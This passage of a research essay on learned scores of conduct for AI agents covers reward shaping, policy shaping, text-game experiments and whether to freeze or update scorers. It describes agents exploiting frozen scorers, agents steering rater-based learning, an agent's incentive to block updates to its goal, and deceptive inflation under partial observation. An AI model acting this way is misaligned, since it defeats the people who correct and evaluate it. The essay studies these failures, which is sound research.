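With a weight of 0.1, the robot pushes through the visitors, just as it would without a scorer. With a weight of 10, it never delivers anything, because even a small nuisance to a porter outweighs the delivery. With any weight between 0.5 and 8, it goes round the visitors.

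That range holds only for this corridor and these units. If somebody rescales the task rewards to 100 and 80, the range moves to between 5 and 80, and a robot with a weight of 1 starts pushing through people again. It also matters whether a reward is given once or every second. If a friendly chat with the visitors earns 0.2 a second and the delivery earns 10 once, a minute of chatting earns 12, which is more than the delivery.

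The score's effect on behaviour also depends on the other terms in the objective, such as the drives concerning pain, hunger and curiosity in Byrnes's imagined robot. Byrnes compares the robot to people, who have both selfish and prosocial drives and sometimes help others and sometimes put themselves first. He sees no strong reason to expect the prosocial terms to outweigh the others. Freezing the scorer doesn't ensure that the score keeps affecting behaviour if another module, such as LeCun's configurator, can set the score's weight to zero.

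### Marking down individual actions

Policy shaping leaves the task reward alone and changes how the agent ranks its options. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action in the present situation. The designers then subtract a penalty from the Q-value of any action that the scorer rates as too harmful:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − P if f(a) > τ, and Q(c, a) otherwise

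Here c is the context, a is the action, f(a) is the scorer's estimate of how wrong the action is, τ is the threshold and P is the penalty.

Suppose the robot's Q-values for its three options are 10, 8 and 0, the scorer's estimates are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 10 lowers the Q-value of pushing through from 10 to 0, so the robot goes round. A penalty of 1 lowers it only to 9, so the robot still pushes through. The size of the penalty therefore matters, but a large penalty does less damage than a large weight in a sum, because going round scores 0.2, below the threshold, and isn't penalised.

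If all three options crossed the threshold, each would lose the same amount, so their ranking would stay the same and the robot would push through after all.

Policy shaping can prevent harm during training because the scorer rates an action before the agent takes it. With reward shaping alone, an agent has to hit somebody to learn that hitting people lowers its reward. But policy shaping depends on how an action looks beforehand, while reward shaping can take account of what happened. With policy shaping alone, the Q-values also come only from the task reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid situations in which every useful action is harmful.

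### Setting a limit

A hard limit does away with the exchange rate between harm and task reward. The planner looks for the highest task reward among plans that satisfy

S(s[t]) ≥ m for every predicted state from s[1] to s[T]

where m is the lowest acceptable score. With m = −2, the robot goes round whether the delivery is worth 10 or 10 million. With m = −0.5, it can only stay put, so a limit that is too strict stops the agent just as a heavy weight does. A single false alarm is enough to rule out a plan.

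Designers also need a fallback for when no plan satisfies the limit. The robot could stop, but that would be dangerous if it blocked a fire exit. Designers must also decide whether the limit applies only to the most likely predicted future or also to one with a 1% chance. As with the threshold on pain ratings, differences in score between permitted plans don't affect the robot's choice. If one plan's worst score is −1.9 and another's is 0, the robot takes whichever delivers sooner.

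### Summing costs over predicted futures

In LeCun's design, the score enters the sum of predicted costs as part of the intrinsic cost, and the critic estimates the cost of whatever happens after the plan ends. If that estimate counts once, at the last predicted state, the total is

F = IC(s[1]) + … + IC(s[T]) + TC(s[T])

For example, a robot carrying hot soup might plan three steps ahead. Taking a short cut behind an occupied chair has a penalty of 1 per step, and waiting has a penalty of 2 per step, so the short cut's total over three steps is lower, at 3 against 6. But the short cut leaves the robot behind somebody who is about to stand up. If the critic estimates the later penalty at 7 for the short cut and 0 for waiting, the totals become 10 and 6, and the robot waits.

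The diagrams in LeCun's slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022) apply the whole cost, including the critic, at every predicted state. This could count the same later harm several times, which would give expected future costs more influence than present ones.

In LeCun's design, the agent stores past states and their intrinsic costs in memory and trains the critic on them. The ratings therefore influence the agent through both the scorer and the critic, and the critic keeps changing even when the scorer is frozen.

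LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. It can then adjust a whole sequence of actions to lower the cost, without trying alternatives at random. If the agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions, such small changes are impossible, so LeCun suggests dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequence out of the best shorter ones.

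### Goofus and Gallant in three text worlds

In 2021, two research teams tested learned scores of conduct in text games, where the player reads a description of a scene and responds with a command. The smaller study reused a classifier that Frazier and colleagues had trained on the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*. Their best version matched the strip's labels on 90.8% of new sentences, better than the 20 people they tested.

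Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, attached this classifier to agents in three small worlds.

| World | Task | Where norms come in |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Put on sports gear, join the team meeting, go out to the playground | The agent can help or interrupt teammates, but needs to do neither |
| Superhero | Find out about a bank robbery and stop it | Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking questions and talking the robbers into surrender |
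| Clerk | Find and stamp forms in a post office | Helping a customer or colleague makes the agent lose the reward for a form |

The agent chose from a list of possible commands. The classifier needed sentences, so crowd workers described how someone in the agent's role would carry out each command. The team kept three descriptions per command, and the program picked one at random each time.

For each sentence the classifier produces two numbers, L₊ for normative and L₋ for non-normative. Al Nahian and colleagues used them in three ways:

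- GG-pos changes the reward to R_task × L₊.
- GG-mix changes the reward to R_task × (L₊ − L₋).
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. It multiplies Lₐ, the number from which the agent computes its probability of choosing action a, by (L₊ − L₋).

The baseline was the same kind of agent, an actor-critic system, trained on the task reward alone.

All three formulas multiply by the classifier's verdict. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by even a favourable verdict still gives zero. Two negative values also give a positive product. If Lₐ for shooting the robbers is −2 and the verdict is −1.5, the product is +3, so a bad action that the agent was unlikely to choose becomes more likely.

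The team trained each agent five times in each world. In the Playground and Superhero worlds, all the agents learned to get the maximum task reward, but they did so in different ways. In the Superhero world, the baseline agents favoured the short, violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one and GG-shaped took it more than half the time.

In Clerk World, where helping people conflicted with the task, GG-pos and GG-mix rarely helped anyone. GG-shaped helped much more, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that policy shaping copes better with difficult trade-offs, but the low task score could also mean that GG-shaped's penalty for ignoring people was too heavy. The researchers note that designers can scale the classifier's output to change how often the agent helps.

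In the Playground experiment, GG-pos and GG-shaped chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time, while the baseline learned that such actions were unnecessary. This result is weaker than it seems because the team counted an action as normative if it was neither part of the task nor a cause of failure, which, read literally, includes making fun of teammates.

The classifier's output also gives reason for caution. These are its average probabilities for some of the actions, across the three descriptions of each:

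| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Talk the robbers into surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these figures, walking south is worse than beating an informant, and shooting the robbers is slightly better than persuading them to surrender. The averages don't readily explain why GG-pos and GG-mix learned the peaceful route so reliably.

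The wording of the descriptions had a large effect on the agents' behaviour. The team trained GG-mix in Superhero World on one set of descriptions at a time, with the same world and actions each time. Two sets produced agents that strongly preferred normative actions, while the third produced a mixture. The team didn't test a perfect classifier, so the experiment can't separate errors in the classifier from problems with the formulas.

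### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was much larger in scale and did include a perfect scorer. Its test suite, Jiminy Cricket, contains 25 adventure games published by Infocom in the 1980s, with 1,838 locations in all.

The games show why a task reward may need correcting. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another gives no reward for helping an old man.

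A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The researchers meant these labels only for measuring behaviour, so they had to base the scorer on another source of moral knowledge.

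The scorer was RoBERTa-large, a language model trained further on examples from the commonsense part of ETHICS. Its accuracy on a hard set of commonsense questions was 63.4%. It received each command as a short sentence, such as "I take lamp.", with no description of the scene.

In the agent, called CALM, an early language model (GPT-2) proposes commands and a second network learns Q-values to choose among them. The team used the scorer for policy shaping, subtracting 10 from the Q-value of any action scored over a threshold. They say this "effectively bans" the action, though the agent still acts when every option is over the threshold. They also tried reward shaping, which subtracted a fixed 0.5 from the reward for each action the scorer marked as immoral.

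Each method started from five positions in each game, which made 125 experiments per method. Harm in the table is the total seriousness of what the agent did to others in one episode. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned. The perfect scorer used the students' labels.

| Agent | Harm | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | 2.59 | 0.88% |
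| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM, learned scorer, reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM, learned scorer, policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, perfect scorer, reward shaping | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| CALM, perfect scorer, policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the learned scorer cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and reduced it in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables support the lower figures.) Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the reduction. The agent also did less harm throughout training, not only at the end.

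The perfect scorer cut harm by 96%, so the learned scorer achieved about two-fifths of the reduction possible with the same agent. Better moral knowledge alone might not close the gap, because the learned scorer was given only the command, while the perfect scorer reflected what happened in the game. A command's harm can depend on where the agent is, since "I drop match" is harmless beside a sink but arson in a hayloft.

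Reward shaping did worse than policy shaping with either scorer. However, Hendrycks and colleagues report results for only one size of reward penalty, and a larger one might have narrowed the difference. They also point out that reward shaping can respond to an action's consequences, and suggest combining it with policy shaping.

In one variation, the team dropped the threshold and subtracted 10 times the scorer's output from every action's Q-value. A harmless command with a score of 0.2 then lost 2 points, while another with a score of 0.05 lost half a point. This heavy penalty on a noisy score raised harm to 2.42 and reduced progress to 3.08%.

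The second variation replaced the commonsense scorer with one trained on the ETHICS rankings of how pleasant a situation is. This agent did more harm overall (2.44) but made slightly more progress (3.96%). It also did less of the most serious kind of harm, 0.040 per episode compared with 0.054. Scorers trained on different questions can therefore prevent different harms, even with the same agent and threshold method.

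The biggest limitation is that these agents played very poorly. They earned less than 4% of the available points, so they seldom reached the parts of a game where success requires doing something wrong. The expert took few unnecessary immoral actions but still accumulated 14.12 points of harm by finishing. A competent agent under the same ban might have to choose between losing the game and finding a way around the scorer. The penalty also only discouraged bad actions, so it gave the agents no reason to help anyone.

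### Language models as agents

In both 2021 experiments, a language model supplied possible commands or a moral verdict, and a separate network chose the action. Language models have since become agents themselves, and researchers can reward their conduct directly.

MACHIAVELLI (2023), a benchmark co-created by two of the Jiminy Cricket researchers, also uses text adventures, but with language models as the players. It measures the trade-off between earning reward and avoiding harm. Benchmarks like this measure behaviour after training but don't change it on their own.

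*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment in which the reward was based on conduct. The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, such as medicine, law and engineering.

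Each conversation came with its own criteria. In one, a user asks about a medical study the assistant cited earlier, which the user can't find. A good answer must retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing citations and offer only claims that the user can check. These criteria are much more specific than Byrnes's five items, which are the same for every frame.

The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the desired trait. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the usual data. Mixing the data is another way to combine objectives. The two kinds of reward applied to different conversations, so the share of the data partly determined how much each reward influenced training, as a weight would in a sum.

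On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The more informative results come from 53 other evaluations, including MACHIAVELLI. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

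The researchers then tested whether the reward or the conversations had caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, the model rewarded for the traits was significantly better than the baseline on seven, and the other model was significantly better on none. Because only the reward differed, this is stronger evidence that a score for conduct can change behaviour than either of the text-game studies provides.

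The effects also spread beyond the subjects in training. A model that received trait rewards only in conversations about health did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations of other subjects. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations.

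As the robot in the corridor shows, an agent can avoid doing wrong by doing nothing, and some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. In ordinary chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. In an evaluation about people who depend emotionally on a chatbot, the score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, while refusals rose from 7% to 40%.

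Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, however. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. Seven of the 20 tested traits the model had been trained to show. On the other 13, the average gain was smaller, at about 0.06. The trained model also did at least as well as the baseline in tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

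A model might behave well only because a test looks like a test. This is less likely in the 16 of 53 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so part of the larger overall gain may depend on artificial test questions.

The researchers also tried to undo the training by prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice.

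In another test, they trained models to give bad medical advice. On three broader evaluations of conduct, the scores of the model with trait rewards fell by an average of about 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore account for some or all of the difference.

### What remained of the human labels

Jiminy Cricket used crowd workers' judgements to train the scorer and the students' annotations to measure the results, so an agent couldn't get a good result merely by exploiting mistakes in its own scorer.

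Jagadeesh and colleagues don't specify whether people or a model graded the answers during training. They derived the traits from earlier work on AI safety and used a language model to turn them into conversations. Human judgements do appear in the evaluations, some of which use criteria written by doctors.

Constitutional AI (2022), an earlier method, replaces human raters more explicitly. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback then reinforces those principles. Luu and colleagues similarly used Gemini in place of human raters to rate robots' attempts at a task.

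In these methods, people provide a few general descriptions instead of judging thousands of particular cases, which makes it practical to cover many more situations. But because nobody asks people about particular cases, the designers no longer find out, for example, that six of 20 people hate being teased. A model's grades may be more consistent than people's, but that doesn't show that different people would accept them. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that their traits are not meant to settle which values AI should have, and that this question needs collective input.

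### Robots among people

A language model can rate a text agent's actions directly because they are already words, but a physical robot first has to convert its movements into a form its scorer can use.

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a learned score, but the score measured whether the arm had completed its task rather than its conduct. Ozbey and colleagues came closer to scoring conduct with a model that predicts how appropriate people find a household robot's actions. However, they tested only the model's predictions, not whether a robot trained or steered by it would behave better.

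Policy shaping would suit a robot that chooses from a short list of actions, such as vacuuming now or later. It is less suitable for a robot moving through a crowd, which continually adjusts its speed and direction and has no list of actions to mark down. A penalty on predicted paths would suit that robot better, but raters would have to judge how closely and how fast it passes people, since a label such as "crosses the room" would cover both considerate and frightening paths.

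## Should the scorer be frozen or kept up to date?

Byrnes's imagined designers freeze the Prosociality Score Model before the robot starts to use it. They could instead keep sending new footage to raters and retrain the scorer on their ratings. Freezing the scorer keeps the robot's goal from changing, so any mistakes in it remain. Updating it lets people correct those mistakes, but may also let the robot influence the corrections.

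### Reasons to freeze

LeCun wants the cost to be immutable to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse" or a drift towards bad behaviour. He gives this argument in one sentence, which Byrnes quotes in full. He doesn't describe the collapse, but we can imagine an extreme case. If a training algorithm could adjust the cost module to lower the agent's total cost, the easiest solution would be to make the module output zero for everything, which would leave the agent with no reason to do anything.

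Retraining on new human ratings avoids that problem, because the algorithm fits the scorer to the ratings instead of lowering the cost. However, the agent's behaviour may affect what the scorer learns from the ratings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. A banker gets a reward of 10 and a doctor gets 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals their opinion. But if the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

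Suppose that visiting the mother also costs a bus fare worth 1 point in either career. The child takes the bus, because asking the mother yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Yet in either career, the child would have been better off without the fare. An agent with a riggable learning process can therefore choose an action that is worse by every goal it might adopt.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it has this form:

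P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The history affects the learned reward only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

Even a household robot with ordinary abilities could break this condition. Suppose its designers retrain the scorer every month on the residents' ratings, and one resident rates much more generously than the other. A robot that plans beyond the next retraining could raise its future scores by spending the month with that resident. Freezing the scorer prevents this, and designers could also reduce the problem by using raters who never meet the robot and footage that it didn't select.

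An agent that plans only by its present scorer has a different incentive, which is to keep that scorer from being updated. Byrnes points out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop others from changing that goal. If the present scorer rewards praise and the next one won't, the robot can expect to collect less praise after the update, so it has a reason to avoid the update.

Freezing also gives designers a fixed scorer to test. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to search a frozen scorer for weaknesses and a second to detect the resulting exploits from the scorer's internal representations. The findings of such a search, like measurements of error and calibration, apply to the version tested, so designers have to test again after each retraining.

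### Reasons to update

The main problem with freezing is that the agent changes. In Byrnes's design, raters may see a robot that flails around at random. As the robot learns to cook, carry things and talk to people, its behaviour looks less and less like the footage used to train its scorer. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes learned rewards of this kind as "local", meaning they are useful only near the agent's current behaviour.

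A learned reward can also go stale because the world changes. A robot handing out drinks at close range might have seemed friendly to raters in 2019 but alarming in the middle of a pandemic. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats this as a separate fault from exploitation because it can happen even if no agent has looked for the reward's weaknesses.

### Tests in simulated robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, giving 700 answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. The clips came from the agent's behaviour throughout training, and the scorer kept learning from the new answers.

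In a separate test, the researchers trained the scorer only on comparisons collected at the beginning, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent faced different situations as it trained, and that the scorer had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips came from an untrained agent, which probably lost many points and won few, so the scorer had little chance to learn that winning a point was good.

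That was a hard test for a frozen scorer, because its training data showed almost no competent play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested frozen scorers under more favourable conditions, using nine Atari games and agents that began by imitating an expert. The largest labelling schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 made before the main training and the rest spread over 50 million steps. Other schedules had 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. In most runs, a program answered the comparisons using the game's true score.

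For each game, the researchers then froze the scorer from the most successful run on the full schedule and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose scorers were still learning, even though having a fully trained scorer from the start should have made learning easier. They did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The new agents found loopholes in the scorer, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

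Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the scorer only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, any exploit that became common appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down and the scorer learned to stop rewarding it.

A scorer could train one good agent and then fail with another because the 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the first agent's experience. They corrected the mistakes that the first agent happened to reveal, and a new agent could find others. The scorers were also less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, so in some games the agent could exploit badly timed rewards. For example, if a scorer rewards an agent for approaching a key instead of picking it up, the agent can keep walking back and forth.

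Continued labelling did not correct mistakes that came from the annotators. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

### Tests with several rounds of labelling

DeepMind's experiment is closer to the rating of observed behaviour. People gave spoken or written tasks to an agent in a simulated house, and raters watched recordings and marked moments of progress or error. For one task, building a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned only by imitation. They used the marks to train a scorer, then used the scorer to train a better agent. They then collected 66,000 more episodes with the better agent, added them to the data and repeated the process. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it outscored people on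 that task. But the second scorer also had more than twice as much data, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using newer behaviour.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, help to separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. They ran four rounds of labelling and retraining with a small language model, and used a larger model in place of human raters. Each round produced comparisons for 1,000 requests. In one version, each scorer learned only from the latest round, so it had no more data than the first scorer. The results still improved greatly, and the policy no longer collapsed when training took it far from its original behaviour.

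Keeping the labels from every round worked even better, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a new scorer may not repair an agent that has already exploited an old one. The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original policy and train it with the new scorer. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover. For a household robot, restarting could mean discarding much of what it had learned since its release.

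In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies. Their scorer predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer, and it stayed fixed while the language model trained. The model's result on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training, although the scorer's ratings kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

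The team added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the discovered habits to the original 30,000, retrained the scorer and started again. The benchmark result rose and fell as before, but this time the model exploited mostly different weaknesses, so an audit of the old scorer would have missed most of them. The old and new scorers had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons (78.48% and 78.61%), so this measure did not reveal the change in weaknesses.

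This experiment tested a single repair, not continual relabelling by people. The team, rather than psychologists, chose the preferred replies in the new comparisons, selecting ones that avoided the known habits and that the old scorer had rated highly. Relying on those ratings could have passed the old scorer's other mistakes to the new one.

Keeping the scorer frozen and adding penalties to its scores worked better. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and could add one penalty for a habit that the scorer seemed to reward. A third model checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied. With these penalties, the late benchmark average was 3.84. The agent's objective still changed during training, based on a language model's judgement of which habits to penalise.

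Two other 2026 experiments trained models that write grading criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) reports that alternating between training the criteria writer and training the policy gave better results than training the writer first and freezing it. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the criteria writer improved more when it trained on the current policy's answers, and further training on the original policy's answers could make it worse. More training on old behaviour therefore can't replace new examples. But *EvoLM* uses no outside labels, so its updates can't reflect changes in people's opinions.

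### Hibbard's revision and Yudkowsky's answer

Hibbard had already abandoned the frozen recogniser in 2004, three years after proposing it. Hibbard (2006) quotes the revision from his email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI who had criticised the original proposal. Hibbard wrote that supervised learning could produce static abilities to recognise people and their happiness, but that "it would be safer to make these abilities dynamic" because the world keeps changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

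Hibbard's revised design has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to behave, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognises. Hibbard compares this to the way people keep learning to read one another's expressions.

The word "currently" makes the design circular, because the recogniser helps decide whose agreement counts. If it mistakes one talking doll for a person, millions of real people can correct the mistake. But if talking dolls outnumber people, the dolls' recorded agreement could confirm it.

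Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *Magical Categories* that even if the revision worked, the agent would mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which he chose because they are easy to make.

Hibbard's revision assumes that raters remain independent of the agent, so their agreement provides new information. Yudkowsky assumes an agent powerful enough to create whatever counts as a rater and an answer. In Hibbard's design, agreement trains the recogniser, while happiness rewards behaviour. The agent would therefore gain from producing false agreement only if its behaviour could take account of how that agreement would change the recogniser and raise later rewards, the kind of influence that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Yudkowsky's objection depends on this condition, but he doesn't state it.

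Freezing the recogniser would not answer Yudkowsky's similar objection to Hibbard's 2001 proposal. The Atari results don't answer it either, because those agents could influence their annotators only through what the clips showed. A chatbot that talks to its raters every day may be able to flatter them, but it can't manufacture people. It has more influence than an Atari agent and far less than the superintelligence Yudkowsky imagined.

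### When the scorer's inputs change meaning

A scorer's judgements can change even when its weights are frozen. Byrnes asked in the comments under his essay how LeCun's intrinsic cost could be immutable if the internal representation it takes as input keeps changing as the agent learns.

Suppose the representation contains two numbers, z₁ for smiling and z₂ for crying, and the frozen scorer computes

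S = 2z₁ − 3z₂

A smiling person gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, for a score of 2. After further learning, the agent may use the first number for crying and the second for smiling. Its world model can predict events just as well as before, because it has learned the new arrangement. But the same smiling person now gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, for a score of −3, even though the scorer's weights haven't changed. Real representations have many more numbers and would probably change less neatly, but the problem is the same. The scorer would have to change along with the representation to keep giving the same events the same scores.

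Designers could give the scorer its own frozen encoder, which would always turn a given camera image into the same features. This would work for events the robot has filmed, but not for the predicted futures that a planner also needs to score, because those exist only in the changing representation. Designers could also keep the original rated clips, run them through each new version of the encoder and refit the scorer to the old ratings. Refitting changes the scorer's weights to preserve what the raters meant, at least on those clips.

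Ibarz and colleagues tried to share learned features between the policy and the scorer, but training became unstable whether they shared weights or copied them from the policy to the scorer. They don't give a cause, and their scorer was also learning, so this is only weak evidence about a frozen scorer.

Roman Leventov, who commented on drafts of Byrnes's essay, replied that immutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module can be one that learns very slowly, with engineers changing it only between versions of the AI. The world model could learn just as slowly, so that the critic, interpretability tools and people's understanding of the system could keep up. He suggested that the more abstract levels of the world model might need to stay nearly constant for five years at a time to give people time to adjust.

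Leventov's proposal would largely solve the problem of changing inputs, because engineers could refit and test the scorer whenever the representation changed. But the agent would learn more slowly. A robot that can't revise its general picture of the world for five years may cope badly with new technology or customs, and its scorer would be just as out of date. The proposal also relaxes LeCun's rule against outside modification, unless that rule applies only to a version already in use.

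### Comparing schedules

| Schedule | When the scorer changes | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never, once the agent starts to use it | Designers can test the exact scorer that the agent will use | Mistakes remain and the labels become outdated |
| Periodic relabelling | Between training rounds or released versions | People can correct mistakes, and designers can test each new scorer | The agent can exploit a mistake until the next update |
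| Continuous | Throughout the agent's training or use | People can respond soon after an exploit appears | Designers have little time for testing, and the agent's behaviour constantly affects the training data |

Even a scorer that is updated "continuously" stays fixed between updates. Ibarz and colleagues kept theirs fixed for 100,000 agent steps at a time. When people supplied the labels, they did so about every six hours, or after roughly 1.2 million steps. Unlike an Atari agent, a household robot can do harm in the six hours between rounds of labelling.

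The labelling rate can also vary. Ibarz and colleagues reduced it to about half the initial rate after 5 million training steps and a tenth after 45 million. This saves work if the agent's behaviour is settling down. If the robot moves to a new country or gains a new ability, the rate should go up again.

Whether to keep old labels depends on whether the standards behind them have changed. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all of them, but their simulated rater's standards never changed. For preferences that change over time, *Controllable AI* describes a method that gives older data exponentially less weight. If the weight halves every year, a three-year-old label counts one-eighth as much as a new one. Designers might want to discount old ratings of acceptable personal distance, but not old ratings of whether somebody was in pain.

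Any update to the scorer also changes the target that the rest of the agent has learned to pursue. Ibarz and colleagues recalculated the rewards with the current scorer whenever the agent learned from stored experience. LeCun's critic learns from stored costs, so these would need similar recalculation. Otherwise the critic would keep predicting the old scorer's outputs.

For a household robot, designers could relabel often while the robot trains in simulation or under supervision, then freeze the scorer for release and update it between versions. If three raters each score five items per clip, labelling 1,000 new clips would take about 18 hours of work at the speed of White and colleagues' participants, and probably longer on a ten-point scale. The new clips should include those the current scorer rates highest, where an exploit would show up, and a random sample to reveal harm the scorer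 has missed.

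## Do the labels measure the intended value?

Suppose the training has gone perfectly, so that the scorer gives every clip exactly the number that the raters would have given it, however unfamiliar the clip. An agent guided by this scorer could still pursue the wrong thing, because the raters' answers may not match what the designers care about. A high score means that people are well off, or that the agent has behaved decently, only if five further things are true:

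1. The raters can see, or correctly infer, everything that matters about the scene.
2. The question is about the value itself, not an outward sign that usually goes with it.
3. The raters judge by the right standards.
4. The scores of separate moments add up to the value of a whole act or a whole life.
5. The scores still track the value when the agent itself brings the scene about.

More clips and a larger network can't make any of these true, since they only bring the scorer closer to the raters.

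### What raters can't see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged videos of a robot learning to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, because raters mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

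In the study behind that post, Christiano and colleagues used robotics tasks whose standard versions penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. They removed the penalty because torque is another quantity that raters can't see in a video. That was reasonable in a simulation, but a robot that helps people out of bed has to limit its force whether or not a rater can see it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which raters see only part of a scene. Let G be the true value of a sequence of events. The rater sees some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief, G_obs, which can be higher or lower than G. With unlimited comparisons from such a rater, standard training produces an agent that maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G.

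Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing this agent with one that does what is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better than the best agent would, and the rater overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent achieves less than the best agent would.

Overjustification is the less obvious failure, since the agent gives the rater better information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best one, the agent must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

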